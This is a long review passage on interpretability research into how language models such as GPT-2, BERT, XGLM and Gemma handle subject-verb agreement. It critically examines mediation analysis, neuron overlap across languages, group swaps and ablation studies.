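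In the invented example above, inserting the neuron's "man" value raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.5, which is 31 percent of the total change on a logarithmic scale. Restoring its "nurse" value lowers the ratio from 4 to 3, which is 10 percent. The neuron therefore looks three times as important by the first measure as by the second.

Effects were also non-additive in these later tests. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once, the peak effect was typically at least 20 percent larger than the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend testing single layers first and treating the result for a group as a joint effect. Liu and Chen cite Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who showed that such interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations.

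A poor replacement value does not always change a study's conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in five models, first with zeros and then with means, and reached the same main conclusions both times. One was that when circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating the circuit for a different task hurt accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. With one of their two selection methods, the average gap was only 0.7 percentage points. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task. Because a better replacement value does not fix low specificity, a study that ablates units for agreement should also measure the damage to other tasks.

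Researchers also can't judge an intervention just by how normal the new activations look, because some of the departures from natural activations that Grant and colleagues describe are harmless. Liu and Chen tested whether two measures of distance from natural activations could identify interventions that succeeded only through their planted pathways. On their task with "he" and "she", the AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5, so the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

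A better test forced every later MLP neuron back into its normal range and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This gave an AUC of 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside that range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones raised it to 0.73–0.85 in most of those cases, but Liu and Chen found no method that worked reliably for all models and tasks.

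## Mediation analysis of agreement in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet

In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues applied Vig and colleagues' method to subject-verb agreement. They swapped the number of the subject, measured how much the model's preference between two verb forms changed, and then set individual neurons to the values they would have had after the swap. In GPT-2, the layers with the most influential neurons depended on whether the verb directly followed its subject, and they concluded that the model has two separate mechanisms for agreement. But if they changed neurons only at the subject, as seems likely, a transformer with a single mechanism could produce both patterns.

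### Six kinds of sentence

Finlayson and colleagues built their prompts from the templates of Lakretz and colleagues, expanding the vocabulary and adding templates for relative clauses. They drew 300 prompts at random for each structure.

| Structure | Example with the right verb | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | nothing |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | nothing |
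| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | one word |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | three words |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | three words, one a noun |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | a clause with its own noun and verb |

In the second structure, the tested verb belongs to the relative clause, so its subject is "lawyers", which comes after the other noun, "friend". When a sentence had a second noun, the researchers tested singular and plural versions of that noun separately. They also tested the relative clauses with and without "that", but the choice made little difference to the neuron results.

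They ran these prompts through the same five sizes of GPT-2 that Vig and colleagues had used. For comparison, they also tested Transformer-XL, which processes text from left to right like GPT-2 but can use more of the earlier text, and XLNet, which is trained to predict words in many different orders.

### From two ratios to one total effect

The basic measure y is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. For the verb "confuse", the two halves of a minimal pair give

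y_sg = p(confuse | The athlete) / p(confuses | The athlete)

y_pl = p(confuses | The athletes) / p(confuse | The athletes)

The total effect compares one fraction before and after the swap, with the same verb form on top both times. If the prompt is "The athlete" and "confuse" is on top, the fraction starts at y_sg. Once the prompt becomes "The athletes", "confuse" is the right form, so the fraction equals y_pl turned upside down. Dividing the new value by the old one and subtracting 1 gives

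TE = (1 / y_pl) / y_sg − 1 = 1 / (y_sg × y_pl) − 1

If y_sg is 0.02 and y_pl is 0.05, the right form is 50 times as probable as the wrong one after the singular subject and 20 times as probable after the plural one. The total effect is 50 × 20 − 1 = 999. Starting from the plural prompt gives the same number.

A model can have a high total effect and still prefer the wrong verb. Suppose a strong bias towards plural verbs makes y_sg 100 times higher, at 2, and y_pl 100 times lower, at 0.0005. The model now prefers the wrong verb after "The athlete", but the product of the two ratios is still 0.001, so the total effect is still 999. A constant bias towards one form cancels out, leaving a measure of how strongly the verb responds to the subject's number.

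Finlayson and colleagues then average the total effect over prompts and verbs. A few extreme values can dominate this average, as they can any average of ratios. If nine prompts have a total effect of 99 and a tenth has 99,999, the mean is 10,089, and the tenth prompt accounts for 99 percent of it.

Vig and colleagues had also tried a bounded measure in their study of gender bias. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1, subtracted one from the other, and compared this difference before and after the intervention, so no effect could exceed 2. If the two halves of each pair are equally easy, the nine ordinary prompts would score 1.64 each and the extreme one would score 1.99, so the extreme one could not dominate. Their findings on gender held up under this and other measures. The total effects for agreement, which are much larger, all use the ratio.

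### Adverbs, attractors and model size

When the verb directly followed its subject, the average total effect in GPT-2 was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. If all prompts were alike, the right form would be about 32 to 71 times as probable as the wrong one. In models with random weights, the total effect was close to zero. The effects for gender bias had stayed below 250. The larger effects for agreement are unsurprising, since training directly rewards a model for predicting grammatical text.

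Adverbs between subject and verb raised the total effect further, most of all in DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an adverb signals that a verb is coming, which makes both verb forms more probable, but the right one more so. Their data show that adverbs do make verbs more probable. However, part of their argument is that similar rises on a logarithmic plot mean a larger absolute gain for the form that was already more probable, and such a gain leaves the ratio between the forms unchanged. If the right form goes from 0.01 to 0.1 and the wrong one from 0.0001 to 0.001, the right form gains far more probability but is still 100 times as probable as the wrong one. To raise the total effect, adverbs must increase the probability of the right form by a larger factor than that of the wrong form, at least on some prompts.

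Prepositional phrases and relative clauses between the subject and verb lowered the total effect. Distance alone can't be the reason, because two adverbs joined by "and" put the subject as far from the verb as "behind the cars" does, without the same drop. Whether the intervening noun was singular or plural hardly mattered in prepositional phrases, but in relative clauses a plural noun lowered the total effect more than a singular one.

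Total effects did not grow steadily with model size, although the researchers had expected them to, because larger models choose the right verb more often. GPT-2 medium had the highest total effect in most structures with a second noun between subject and verb, and the two smallest models had the highest in structures with adverbs. By contrast, Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023), in *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, found that larger T5 models, which turn an input text into an output text, performed better on agreement, particularly with singular subjects.

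The two results are compatible. Suppose a larger model improves on a hard prompt, so that y_sg falls from 1.2 to 0.8 while y_pl stays at 0.1. The model now gets the singular version of the prompt right, but the total effect only rises from about 7 to 11.5. That increase is too small to notice when the average total effect is several thousand, and a small loss of confidence on the easiest prompts can outweigh it.

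### The advantage of plural subjects

A bias towards one form cancels out of the total effect, so Finlayson and colleagues also measured the two halves of each pair separately. Their grammaticality margin, 1/y, is the probability of the right form divided by that of the wrong form. In the example with ratios of 0.02 and 0.05, the margins are 50 and 20.

Plural subjects had a larger margin than singular subjects in every structure, whether the other noun was singular or plural. The researchers suggest that the plural verb is GPT-2's default, as Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes had found for LSTMs. The ablation study of the English LSTM had pointed to the same asymmetry.

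For a given subject, the margin was larger when the other noun had the same number. But even when the two nouns matched, the margin was smaller with a noun between the subject and verb than in simple agreement. Something about the intervening phrase other than a conflict in number must therefore also make agreement harder.

A singular noun before the subject, as in "The friend that the lawyers like", reduced the margin only slightly, whether the subject was singular or plural. A plural noun before the subject greatly reduced the margin for a singular subject, as in "The friends that the lawyer likes", and greatly increased it for a plural subject. This last combination was the only case in which adding a noun produced a larger margin than simple agreement. These results fit the later finding that GPT-2 fails on a singular embedded subject between two plural nouns.

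### Effects layer by layer

Finlayson and colleagues computed each neuron's natural indirect effect on the verb ratio to find out which neurons carry the subject's number. For each structure, they selected the 5 percent of neurons with the largest effects in each layer (about 51 of 1,024 in GPT-2 medium) and plotted their average effect. Selecting these neurons raises the average, but the curves had the same shape when the researchers included all neurons.

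In GPT-2, the curves fell into two groups. When the verb directly followed the subject, in simple agreement and within relative clauses, the effects kept increasing towards the last layer. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0, which holds the word embeddings, and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped sharply to zero at the top. The peak was also lower than in the first group.

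The same two patterns appeared in GPT-2 models of every size, though the peaks were lower in larger models and spread over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues infer that larger models distribute agreement over more neurons. The height of the peaks is weak evidence for this, because it is an average over the top 5 percent of neurons in a layer, which is 38 neurons in GPT-2 small and 80 in GPT-2 XL. If 20 neurons in each layer of both models had an effect of 1 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.53 in GPT-2 small and 0.25 in GPT-2 XL. The wider spread over layers does not depend on averaging over a fixed percentage of neurons.

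In a GPT-2 with random weights, all structures gave a tiny peak at layer 0 and almost nothing above it, so the effects in the trained model come from learning. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns as GPT-2. XLNet showed only one. Its effects approached zero in the final layer for all structures, much like GPT-2's effects for separated subjects. Finlayson and colleagues had predicted that XLNet would treat the structures alike. They attribute the similarity across structures to XLNet's training on many word orders, which may prevent it from developing a special mechanism for adjacent words.

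### Attention heads

The same swap gave no clear results for attention heads in GPT-2 small. Positive and negative effects were about equally common, and for most structures they summed to almost zero, so Finlayson and colleagues warn that the effects may be noise.

Attention may still play a part in agreement. Vig and colleagues had intervened on attention weights, which determine how strongly a head attends to each token. If the agreement study did the same, a weak effect is unsurprising, because a head at "gently" may attend to the subject equally strongly whether it is "kid" or "kids". The head would copy different content in each case, but exchanging the weights does not change that content. In Gemma 2B, a more recent model from Google, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found that one attention head writes the subject's number to the last position of the prompt, where a small set of neurons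 in the final MLP blocks reads it.

Finlayson and colleagues also set each head to zero, which is an ordinary zero ablation. They call the result a controlled indirect effect, a quantity absent from Pearl's framework. One head in the lowest layer mattered in every structure. It always attended to the second word of the prompt, and another low-layer head always attended to the fifth. The researchers take this as a sign that attention in the lower layers relies on where important words usually appear. But the second word is a noun in all these templates, and the fifth is the other noun in "The mother behind the cars", so it is hard to tell a preference for a position from a preference for nouns. The highest layers also had small positive effects in most structures, spread over many heads.

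### Neurons that several structures share

Two structures can have similar curves without relying on the same neurons. Finlayson and colleagues therefore took the top 5 percent of neurons in each layer for each structure and calculated the proportion that each pair of structures shared. Two random selections of this size would share about 5 percent of their neurons.

They compared these overlaps with a table of expected similarities between the structures. They built the table by listing features, such as the number of words between subject and verb, the presence of adverbs or a relative clause, and whether the other noun was singular or plural, and counting how many each pair of structures shared. They describe the table as reflecting human intuitions, though they used only their own. When a first version made "within a relative clause" look too similar to the structures with an intervening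 phrase, they gave distance more weight.

For each model, they reported the layer that best matched the table. The mismatch (the sum of the differences over all pairs of structures) was 443 in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, 486 in layer 8 of XLNet and 510 in layer 15 of Transformer-XL. Choosing the best layer makes each model's match look better than it is overall. In DistilGPT-2, for which they reported every layer, the mismatch ranged from 510 to 1,301.

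The overlaps nevertheless show that structures with similar grammar tend to share influential neurons in GPT-2, although nobody trained the model on grammatical categories. In Transformer-XL, whether the intervening noun was singular or plural seemed to matter more than the kind of phrase it was in. Sentences with a singular noun in a relative clause shared more neurons with the prepositional-phrase sentences than with those with a plural noun in a relative clause. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) counts the study among the causal work on mechanisms shared across constructions, and notes that such work has hardly examined whether constructions also share attention heads.

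XLNet had the lowest overlap in neurons between structures, even though its curves all looked alike. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge this tension, since the structures should share many neurons if XLNet used one mechanism for all of them. The shape of a curve is therefore a poor guide to the number of mechanisms behind it, and the same caution applies to GPT-2.

### One mechanism or two?

Neither the paper nor its appendices specify the word at which the researchers changed the neurons, but it was probably the subject. Vig and colleagues always changed neurons at the word they had swapped, and in this study that word is the subject.

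The results for separated subjects are also consistent only with changing neurons at the subject alone. In "The kids gently", the last word and its embedding stay the same after the swap, so changing a neuron there at layer 0 would have no effect, yet the separated structures had a peak at layer 0. If the researchers had changed each neuron at every word of the prompt, the change at "gently" in the final layer would have directly affected the prediction, but the measured effects in that layer were zero.

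GPT-2 predicts the next word from the final vector at the last position of the prompt.

| Layer of the change | "The athlete" | "The kids gently" |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | can affect everything above it | can affect everything above it |
| Upper-middle layers | stays at the position that predicts the verb | matters only if a later attention head copies it to "gently" |
| Final layer | goes straight into the prediction | cannot affect the prediction |

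In the second column, the subject is also the last word, so the effects can keep growing up to the top layer. In the third, they must fall to zero, because no attention head remains to carry the information to "gently". This holds for any weights and any number of mechanisms. It also explains why a single adverb is enough to produce the second pattern and why adding more words doesn't change it. Similarly, Lasri and colleagues found that removing number from the noun's vector in BERT's last layers no longer affected the verb.

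The control with random weights does not answer this objection. It shows that learning must create the agreement effect, because an untrained model has almost none. But even in a trained model, the architecture limits the layers in which a change at the subject can influence the verb.

XLNet is also a transformer but shows only one pattern, which supports the argument from architecture slightly better than Finlayson and colleagues' explanation, training on many word orders. XLNet normally predicts a word from that word's own position, using a vector that contains the position but not the word itself, so the prediction is not made at the subject's position even when the verb comes right after "The athlete". The argument from architecture therefore implies that XLNet should have a single pattern, the one that ends at zero. Finlayson and colleagues' explanation also predicts a single pattern,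 but not which of the two it should be.

This argument does not prove that GPT-2 has only one mechanism. It explains why the effects drop at the top of the network but not why they peak in the upper-middle layers, which presumably depends on when attention heads copy the number. The two cases also differ in that the model has to move the number to the last word in "The kids gently", whereas in "The athlete" it is already there. Whether these are two mechanisms in a stronger sense depends on whether different neurons then turn the number into a choice of verb. Measuring the neurons at "gently" and comparing them with those at "athlete" would test this. The overlaps do not, because they compare neurons at the subject, which is where the model makes its prediction in "The athlete" but only where the information starts in "The kids gently".

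The best evidence that position does not fully explain the different patterns for adjacent and separated subjects comes from masked models such as BERT, which fill in a blank. These models predict the verb at the blank, never at the subject, yet Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found different patterns for the two cases. They leave open whether the models have two mechanisms or use a single one differently depending on the sentence.

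## Mediation analysis across languages and on groups of neurons

Mueller and colleagues applied the method of Finlayson and colleagues to English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish to test whether a multilingual model uses the same neurons for agreement across languages. In XGLM, which predicts text from left to right, some of the most influential neurons were the same in two languages but most were not, and in multilingual BERT very few were. They also swapped neurons in increasingly large groups. Swapping only part of the network often shifted the model's preference between verb forms more than changing the subject itself did, so other neurons must have had the opposite effect.

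### Five languages and one-token words

Besides the two multilingual models, they tested a separate BERT-type model for each language, and GPT-2 medium for English. XGLM and GPT-2 medium have 25,600 neurons each (1,024 in the embeddings and 1,024 in each of 24 layers). The BERT-type models have 9,984 each (768 in the embeddings and 768 in each of 12 layers).

The sentences were translations of three of the English structures: simple agreement, agreement across a prepositional phrase, and agreement across a relative clause. BERT-type models fill in a blank, so their prompts continue after the missing verb, as in "The doctor near the cars … it".

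Models split rarer words into several tokens. If a model splits "managers" into "manager" and "s", the subject no longer has a single position at which to swap neurons. If it splits only one of two verb forms, the researcher has to compare sequences of different lengths, which has no principled solution in masked models. Mueller and colleagues therefore kept only sentences whose subject and verb were one token each, up to 200 per structure. This removed so many of the original sentences that they wrote a second set with shorter, more common words such as "cats" and "see". The effects by layer were nearly identical in the two sets.

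The restriction still ruled out XLM-R, a newer multilingual masked model that splits too many of the nouns and verbs. Only languages with a lot of training data have enough words that stay whole as single tokens, and four of the five languages studied are Indo-European. The results also don't cover words whose number is marked by a separate token such as "s", which a model may handle by a different mechanism.

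Choosing related languages was partly deliberate. If two similar languages do not share agreement neurons, very different ones are unlikely to.

In every language, the pattern across layers again depended on whether the subject was next to the verb or separated from it, so the dispute over two mechanisms is not limited to English. The patterns differed between the single-language models but were very similar across languages within each multilingual model. Different neurons can produce similar patterns, so the researchers also compared the neurons themselves.

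### Controls for common word pairs and plausibility

A neuron that shifts the model from "observes" to "observe" might respond to which words often occur together, or to which combinations make sense, rather than to grammar. Mueller and colleagues designed a control for each of these two alternatives.

The first uses common English word pairs, such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer". The swap replaces "coaxial" with "police", and the measure is the ratio of the two second words:

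before the swap = p(officer | coaxial) / p(cable | coaxial)

after the swap = p(officer | police) / p(cable | police)

They then computed each neuron's indirect effect on this ratio.

The second control uses typical properties of objects, as in "square TV" and "red apple". One version swaps the adjective and compares the nouns. A longer-range version swaps "The TV is" for "The apple is" and compares "square" with "red".

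For each control and each agreement structure in English, they took the 30 neurons with the largest indirect effects, from any layer. The control sets shared almost no neurons with the agreement sets in either multilingual model, so the agreement neurons are not simply neurons that matter for every next-word prediction.

The controls are less informative about what the neurons do instead. Neither control changes a noun from singular to plural, so a neuron that encodes a noun's number for any purpose, such as choosing between "it" and "they", would pass both. A stricter control would make the same swap, from "doctor" to "doctors", but measure its effect on a later pronoun.

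### Which neurons do structures and languages share?

Two random sets of 30 neurons from a BERT-type model have an 8.6 percent chance of sharing at least one neuron. In a model with 25,600 neurons, the chance is about 3.5 percent. Sharing one neuron out of 30 is an overlap of 3.3 percent, so even an overlap this small can be statistically significant.

Within English, the agreement structures shared many of their top neurons in both multilingual models. The overlap was close to zero in a multilingual BERT with random weights, so the sharing must have come from training.

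Across languages, the overlap in XGLM was significant for all structures but much lower than within one language. In multilingual BERT, it was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences whose subject is separated from the verb. The published comparisons pair English with French, German and Dutch, but not with Finnish, the only language studied from another family.

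In XGLM, an English sentence structure shared about as many neurons with a different structure in French as with its French equivalent. The shared neurons don't seem tied to one type of sentence, which is consistent with their carrying a general signal for grammatical number.

One reason for caution about the XGLM result is that the chance level assumes every neuron in the model is equally likely to rank in the top 30. If influential neurons cluster in certain layers, chance overlaps become more common. If all 30 came from one layer of XGLM, two random selections from that layer would share at least one neuron about 60 percent of the time.

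The other reason is vocabulary. The overlap between the original English sentences and the short-word versions was far from complete, although the grammar was the same. The researchers acknowledge that specific words may account for a notable part of the sharing. Across languages, the overlap was greatest between English and French, which have many words in common but are not the most closely related pair.

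### Swapping neurons in growing groups

Because ranking neurons one at a time does not show what they do together, Mueller and colleagues swapped them in growing groups, as Vig and colleagues had done for gender bias, starting with the neurons that had the largest indirect effects. They added 96 neurons at a time (about 1 percent) in BERT-type models and 128 (0.5 percent) in GPT-2 and XGLM, until they had swapped every neuron and the result equalled the total effect.

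In the following invented example, the input is always "The athlete", and the ratio is the probability of "confuse" divided by that of "confuses".

| Neurons given their value from "The athletes" | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0 |
| Top 25% | 0.2 | 9 |
| Top 50% | 0.8 | 39 |
| Top 75% | 0.8 | 39 |
| All | 0.16 | 7 |

The effect peaks at 39 with half of the neurons swapped, well above the total effect of 7. Swapping the next quarter changes nothing, and swapping the last quarter cuts the ratio to a fifth. Setting these last neurons to their plural values makes the singular verb more probable, so they work against agreement. Without such neurons, the curve would never fall, and its highest point would be the total effect.

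For simple agreement, the real curves peaked after the following percentages of neurons.

| Language | Single-language BERT type | Multilingual BERT | XGLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 25.0 |
| French | 10.6 | 29.8 | 24.0 | |
| German | 8.7 | 6.7 | 18.0 | |
| Dutch | 5.8 | 2.9 | 37.5 | |
| Finnish | 4.8 | | | |

English BERT reached its peak with 5.8 percent of its neurons, or 576, and GPT-2 with 25.0 percent, or 6,400. The curves passed the total effect much earlier, at 1.0 percent in BERT and 17.5 percent in GPT-2. For BERT, 1.0 percent is a single batch, the smallest amount the test can detect, so the true figure could be lower.

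The researchers had expected multilingual models to use a smaller share of their neurons because they have fewer parameters per language, but the table shows no consistent difference. It does suggest that masked models concentrate agreement in fewer neurons than left-to-right models, with French multilingual BERT as an exception.

Part of that contrast may arise because masked models never predict the verb at the subject's position, which limits the layers in which neurons at that position can contribute. The models also differ in size and depth.

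Sentence structure also mattered. In XGLM, when a relative clause with a singular noun separated the subject from the verb, almost every additional batch of neurons increased the effect. Most of the model's neurons seem to contribute a little to agreement in such sentences.

Multilingual BERT had the most striking gap between peak and total effects. For simple agreement, its peak effect was about 340, but its total effect was close to zero. Mueller and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's verb choices can underestimate its sensitivity to grammar, because some neurons carry a strong agreement signal that many others cancel.

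The peak may exaggerate that signal, because the neurons there hold a mix of singular and plural values that no real sentence produces. Selection also raises the peak, since neurons chosen for shifting the verb in one direction will tend to do so together. Running the group test on the untrained network would show how high the peak can get from selection alone.

Later studies have nevertheless identified individual components that work against the right verb, including neurons in Pythia and an attention head in Gemma 2B.

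### Interventions that carry over to another language

The researchers used interventions to find the important neurons in XGLM for each language separately, then compared the lists, so the comparison between languages was not itself an intervention. A more direct test is to use something found in one language to change the verb in another.

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared English and Spanish in Gemma 2B by patching one component at a time. In both languages, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any attention head at the last word, and a head in layer 17 reduced the model's preference for the correct verb.

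They then found that the main direction along which the layer-13 head's outputs varied clearly separated singular from plural subjects. Adding a multiple of the English direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences changed singular verbs to plural ones, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same, so the intervention did not simply disrupt its Spanish.

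This is stronger evidence of sharing than a list of common neurons, because the English signal had the right effect in Spanish. The researchers chose the multiple on separate validation sentences, so the result shows that the direction can control the verb, but not that its natural strength is the same in both languages. Two larger or newer Gemma models had a similar head, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb only for plural subjects.

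Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, extended this kind of test to four models and 15 languages, not all of which have number agreement. They trained a single direction in the residual stream so that replacing a sentence's value along it with that of the other sentence in a minimal pair would change the verb. They then applied the direction to the other languages without further training.

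The directions changed verbs in other languages significantly more than they affected two kinds of control, one with meaningless outcomes, such as "dog" or "run" after "The man beside the car", and one with different constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, but such languages also tend to share more tokens and related words, and the data were too limited to separate these influences. Shared tokens cannot fully explain the transfer, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

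Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, again compared locations, this time of attention heads, across 29 languages and five model families. Their prompts were grammar exercises of the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she". They replaced each head's output with its output for a prompt with a different subject, recorded the effect, and correlated the resulting maps of effects between languages. The maps were more alike for languages whose verbs change with the subject. The map for English was more similar to theirs in the third person singular, where English verbs also change. The main comparison ignores the sign of each effect, so a head that supports the right verb in one language and opposes it in another would count as shared.

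### Features, probes and the conflict over multilingual BERT

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, compared features instead of neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one concept, such as plural nouns. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages.

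For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a probe on the middle layer and used gradients to estimate which 32 features most affected the probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. In Llama, removing all features that ranked highly in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61 percent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it almost as much, to 64 percent.

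These interventions change the model's activations but measure only the probe's answer, so they do not show that Llama uses the features when it generates text. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one shared feature to a multiple of its highest normal value. This often changed the number, tense or gender in the translation, usually without affecting the other two, but for some concepts one feature was not enough. The method had to be tuned separately for each concept and language, and it often needed values far outside the normal range. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the text.

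Other comparisons between languages are only correlational. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) probed individual neurons in 43 languages and found significant overlap between languages, which depended partly on how closely related they were. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the same trend for agreement units in 57 languages.

One correlational study seems to contradict the result for multilingual BERT. de Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, trained probes to distinguish sentences like "The author smiles" from "The author smile" in English, German, French, Hebrew and Russian. They ranked the neurons in the most informative layer by their weight in the probe and kept the top 100 of 768. In multilingual BERT, two languages shared on average about 25 of these neurons when the verb directly followed its subject and 28 when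 many words separated them, compared with the 13 expected by chance.

De Varda and Marelli recorded neurons at the verb, after the model had read it, whereas Mueller and colleagues changed neurons at the subject and measured the prediction of a missing verb. Neurons that respond to a mismatch between subject and verb could be common to several languages even if those that encode whether the subject is singular or plural are not. De Varda and Marelli also kept 13 percent of a layer, while Mueller and colleagues kept 0.3 percent of the whole model, which makes overlap between languages much less likely.

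It is also unclear whether the model depends on the shared neurons. When de Varda and Marelli set the best candidates to zero one at a time, the probe's accuracy did not change significantly in any language. They did not measure the effect on BERT's own predictions. Swapping the shared neurons' activations as a group and checking the model's verb predictions in each language would help resolve the conflict.

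## Selecting units by contrast and then ablating them in recent models

A model with seven billion parameters can have more than 100,000 units in its residual stream, and intervening on them one at a time over thousands of sentences is slow. Functional localisation, a procedure from brain imaging, needs only one run per sentence to select candidate units. Researchers record every unit's activity on two kinds of text, keep the units whose activity differs most between them, and ablate those units as a group.

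Kryvosheieva and colleagues used this procedure to look for the units behind 67 grammatical phenomena in seven open models. On average, ablating the units selected for a phenomenon reduced accuracy more than ablating random units, but the effect varied greatly between models. They also compared lists of units and concluded that different kinds of agreement share units, but they didn't test this by ablation. Because they compared correct sentences with incorrect ones, they may have selected units that respond to errors instead of units that help the model choose the right verb.

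### From brain scans to language models

Neuroscientists define the brain's language network by how it responds rather than by anatomical landmarks. A person in a scanner reads sentences and strings of invented words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND", and the network consists of the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. Damage confined to these areas impairs language but leaves abilities such as arithmetic largely intact.

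AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same reading material to 18 language models: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. For every unit in the layer outputs, they compared the size of its activation on the two kinds of text, using Welch's t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activation sizes on sentences and non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. Suppose one unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, which gives a t of 4.4. A second unit averages 5.0 and 4.5, a larger difference, but its standard deviation is 4, so its t is only 1.4. The statistic is therefore higher for units that distinguish the two kinds of text reliably.

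The researchers then ablated up to 1 percent of the units in ten of the models, starting with the units with the highest t. In GPT-2 XL, ablating 1 percent lowered accuracy on SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests, from 82.7 to 56.0 percent, while ablating the same number of random units lowered it only to 79.4 percent. Gemma-2B was far more fragile, as ablating 0.125 percent of its units lowered accuracy from 81.1 to 56.3 percent on BLiMP, a larger collection of grammatical minimal pairs on which guessing would give 50 percent.

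These units matter for language, but sentences differ from non-words in vocabulary and meaning as well as grammar, so the contrast cannot isolate units specific to grammar. The ablation often destroyed the models' output. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated "fool" over and over. AlKhamissi and colleagues also note that they could not test whether other abilities survive, as they do in patients, because a model that no longer understands its input fails every task posed in words.

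The method was less reliable for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used contrasts from neuroscience for demanding reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs. They found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for understanding beliefs in only four.

### A contrast for each grammatical phenomenon

To isolate grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones from BLiMP, which has 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 phenomena in 12 categories. Three categories concern agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these keys"), and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the word it refers to (anaphor agreement).

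The smallest of the seven models was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest was Mistral-7B, with 7.2 billion. For each phenomenon, the researchers recorded the layer outputs at the last token of every sentence, took absolute values, and kept the 1 percent of units with the highest t-values. The number of units kept ranged from 675 in Falcon3-3B to 1,310 in Mistral-7B.

They first checked whether a phenomenon engages the same units in different sentences. They split each phenomenon's 1,000 pairs in half, used each half to select units separately, and measured the overlap between the two selections. Averaged over the models, the overlap ranged from 63 to 95 percent depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. When they repeated the procedure on grammatical sentences with arbitrary labels, the overlap was only about 1 percent, so units that are simply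 very active or very variable cannot explain the result.

BLiMP's sentences are computer-generated, so both halves of a phenomenon's sentences follow the same patterns, which probably increases the overlap. But the units for subject-verb agreement also overlapped with units selected from other collections, including the corpus sentences of Linzen and colleagues, more than expected by chance (p = 0.03).

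### What the ablations showed

For the causal test, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units using half of each phenomenon's sentence pairs, ablated those units, and measured the model's accuracy on the other half. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across all phenomena and models, in percentage points.

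| Ablation | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Top 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Top 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| Top 1%, set to a mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

In the main test, zeroing the selected 1 percent of units did four and a half times as much damage as zeroing a random 1 percent. At 5 percent, the two effects were much closer, presumably because removing that much of the residual stream disrupts a model whichever units are removed.

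The gap also narrowed with mean ablation, perhaps partly because of the replacement value. The researchers describe the mean as a single average over all units in all layers, not each unit's own average. In five of the models it was almost exactly zero, so mean and zero ablation were nearly the same. Most of the extra damage from random units therefore probably came from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. Mean ablation is thus a weak check in the first five models and is hard to interpret in the other two.

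The results for individual models, again with 1 percent of units set to zero, were very uneven.

| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Falcon3-3B | 5.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.76 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop would be 3.9 points instead of 7.6. In DeepSeek, ablating the selected units had little effect, and the effects were inconsistent across phenomena. Ablation did not have a significantly larger effect on phenomena whose units were selected more reliably, meaning that their two halves shared more units.

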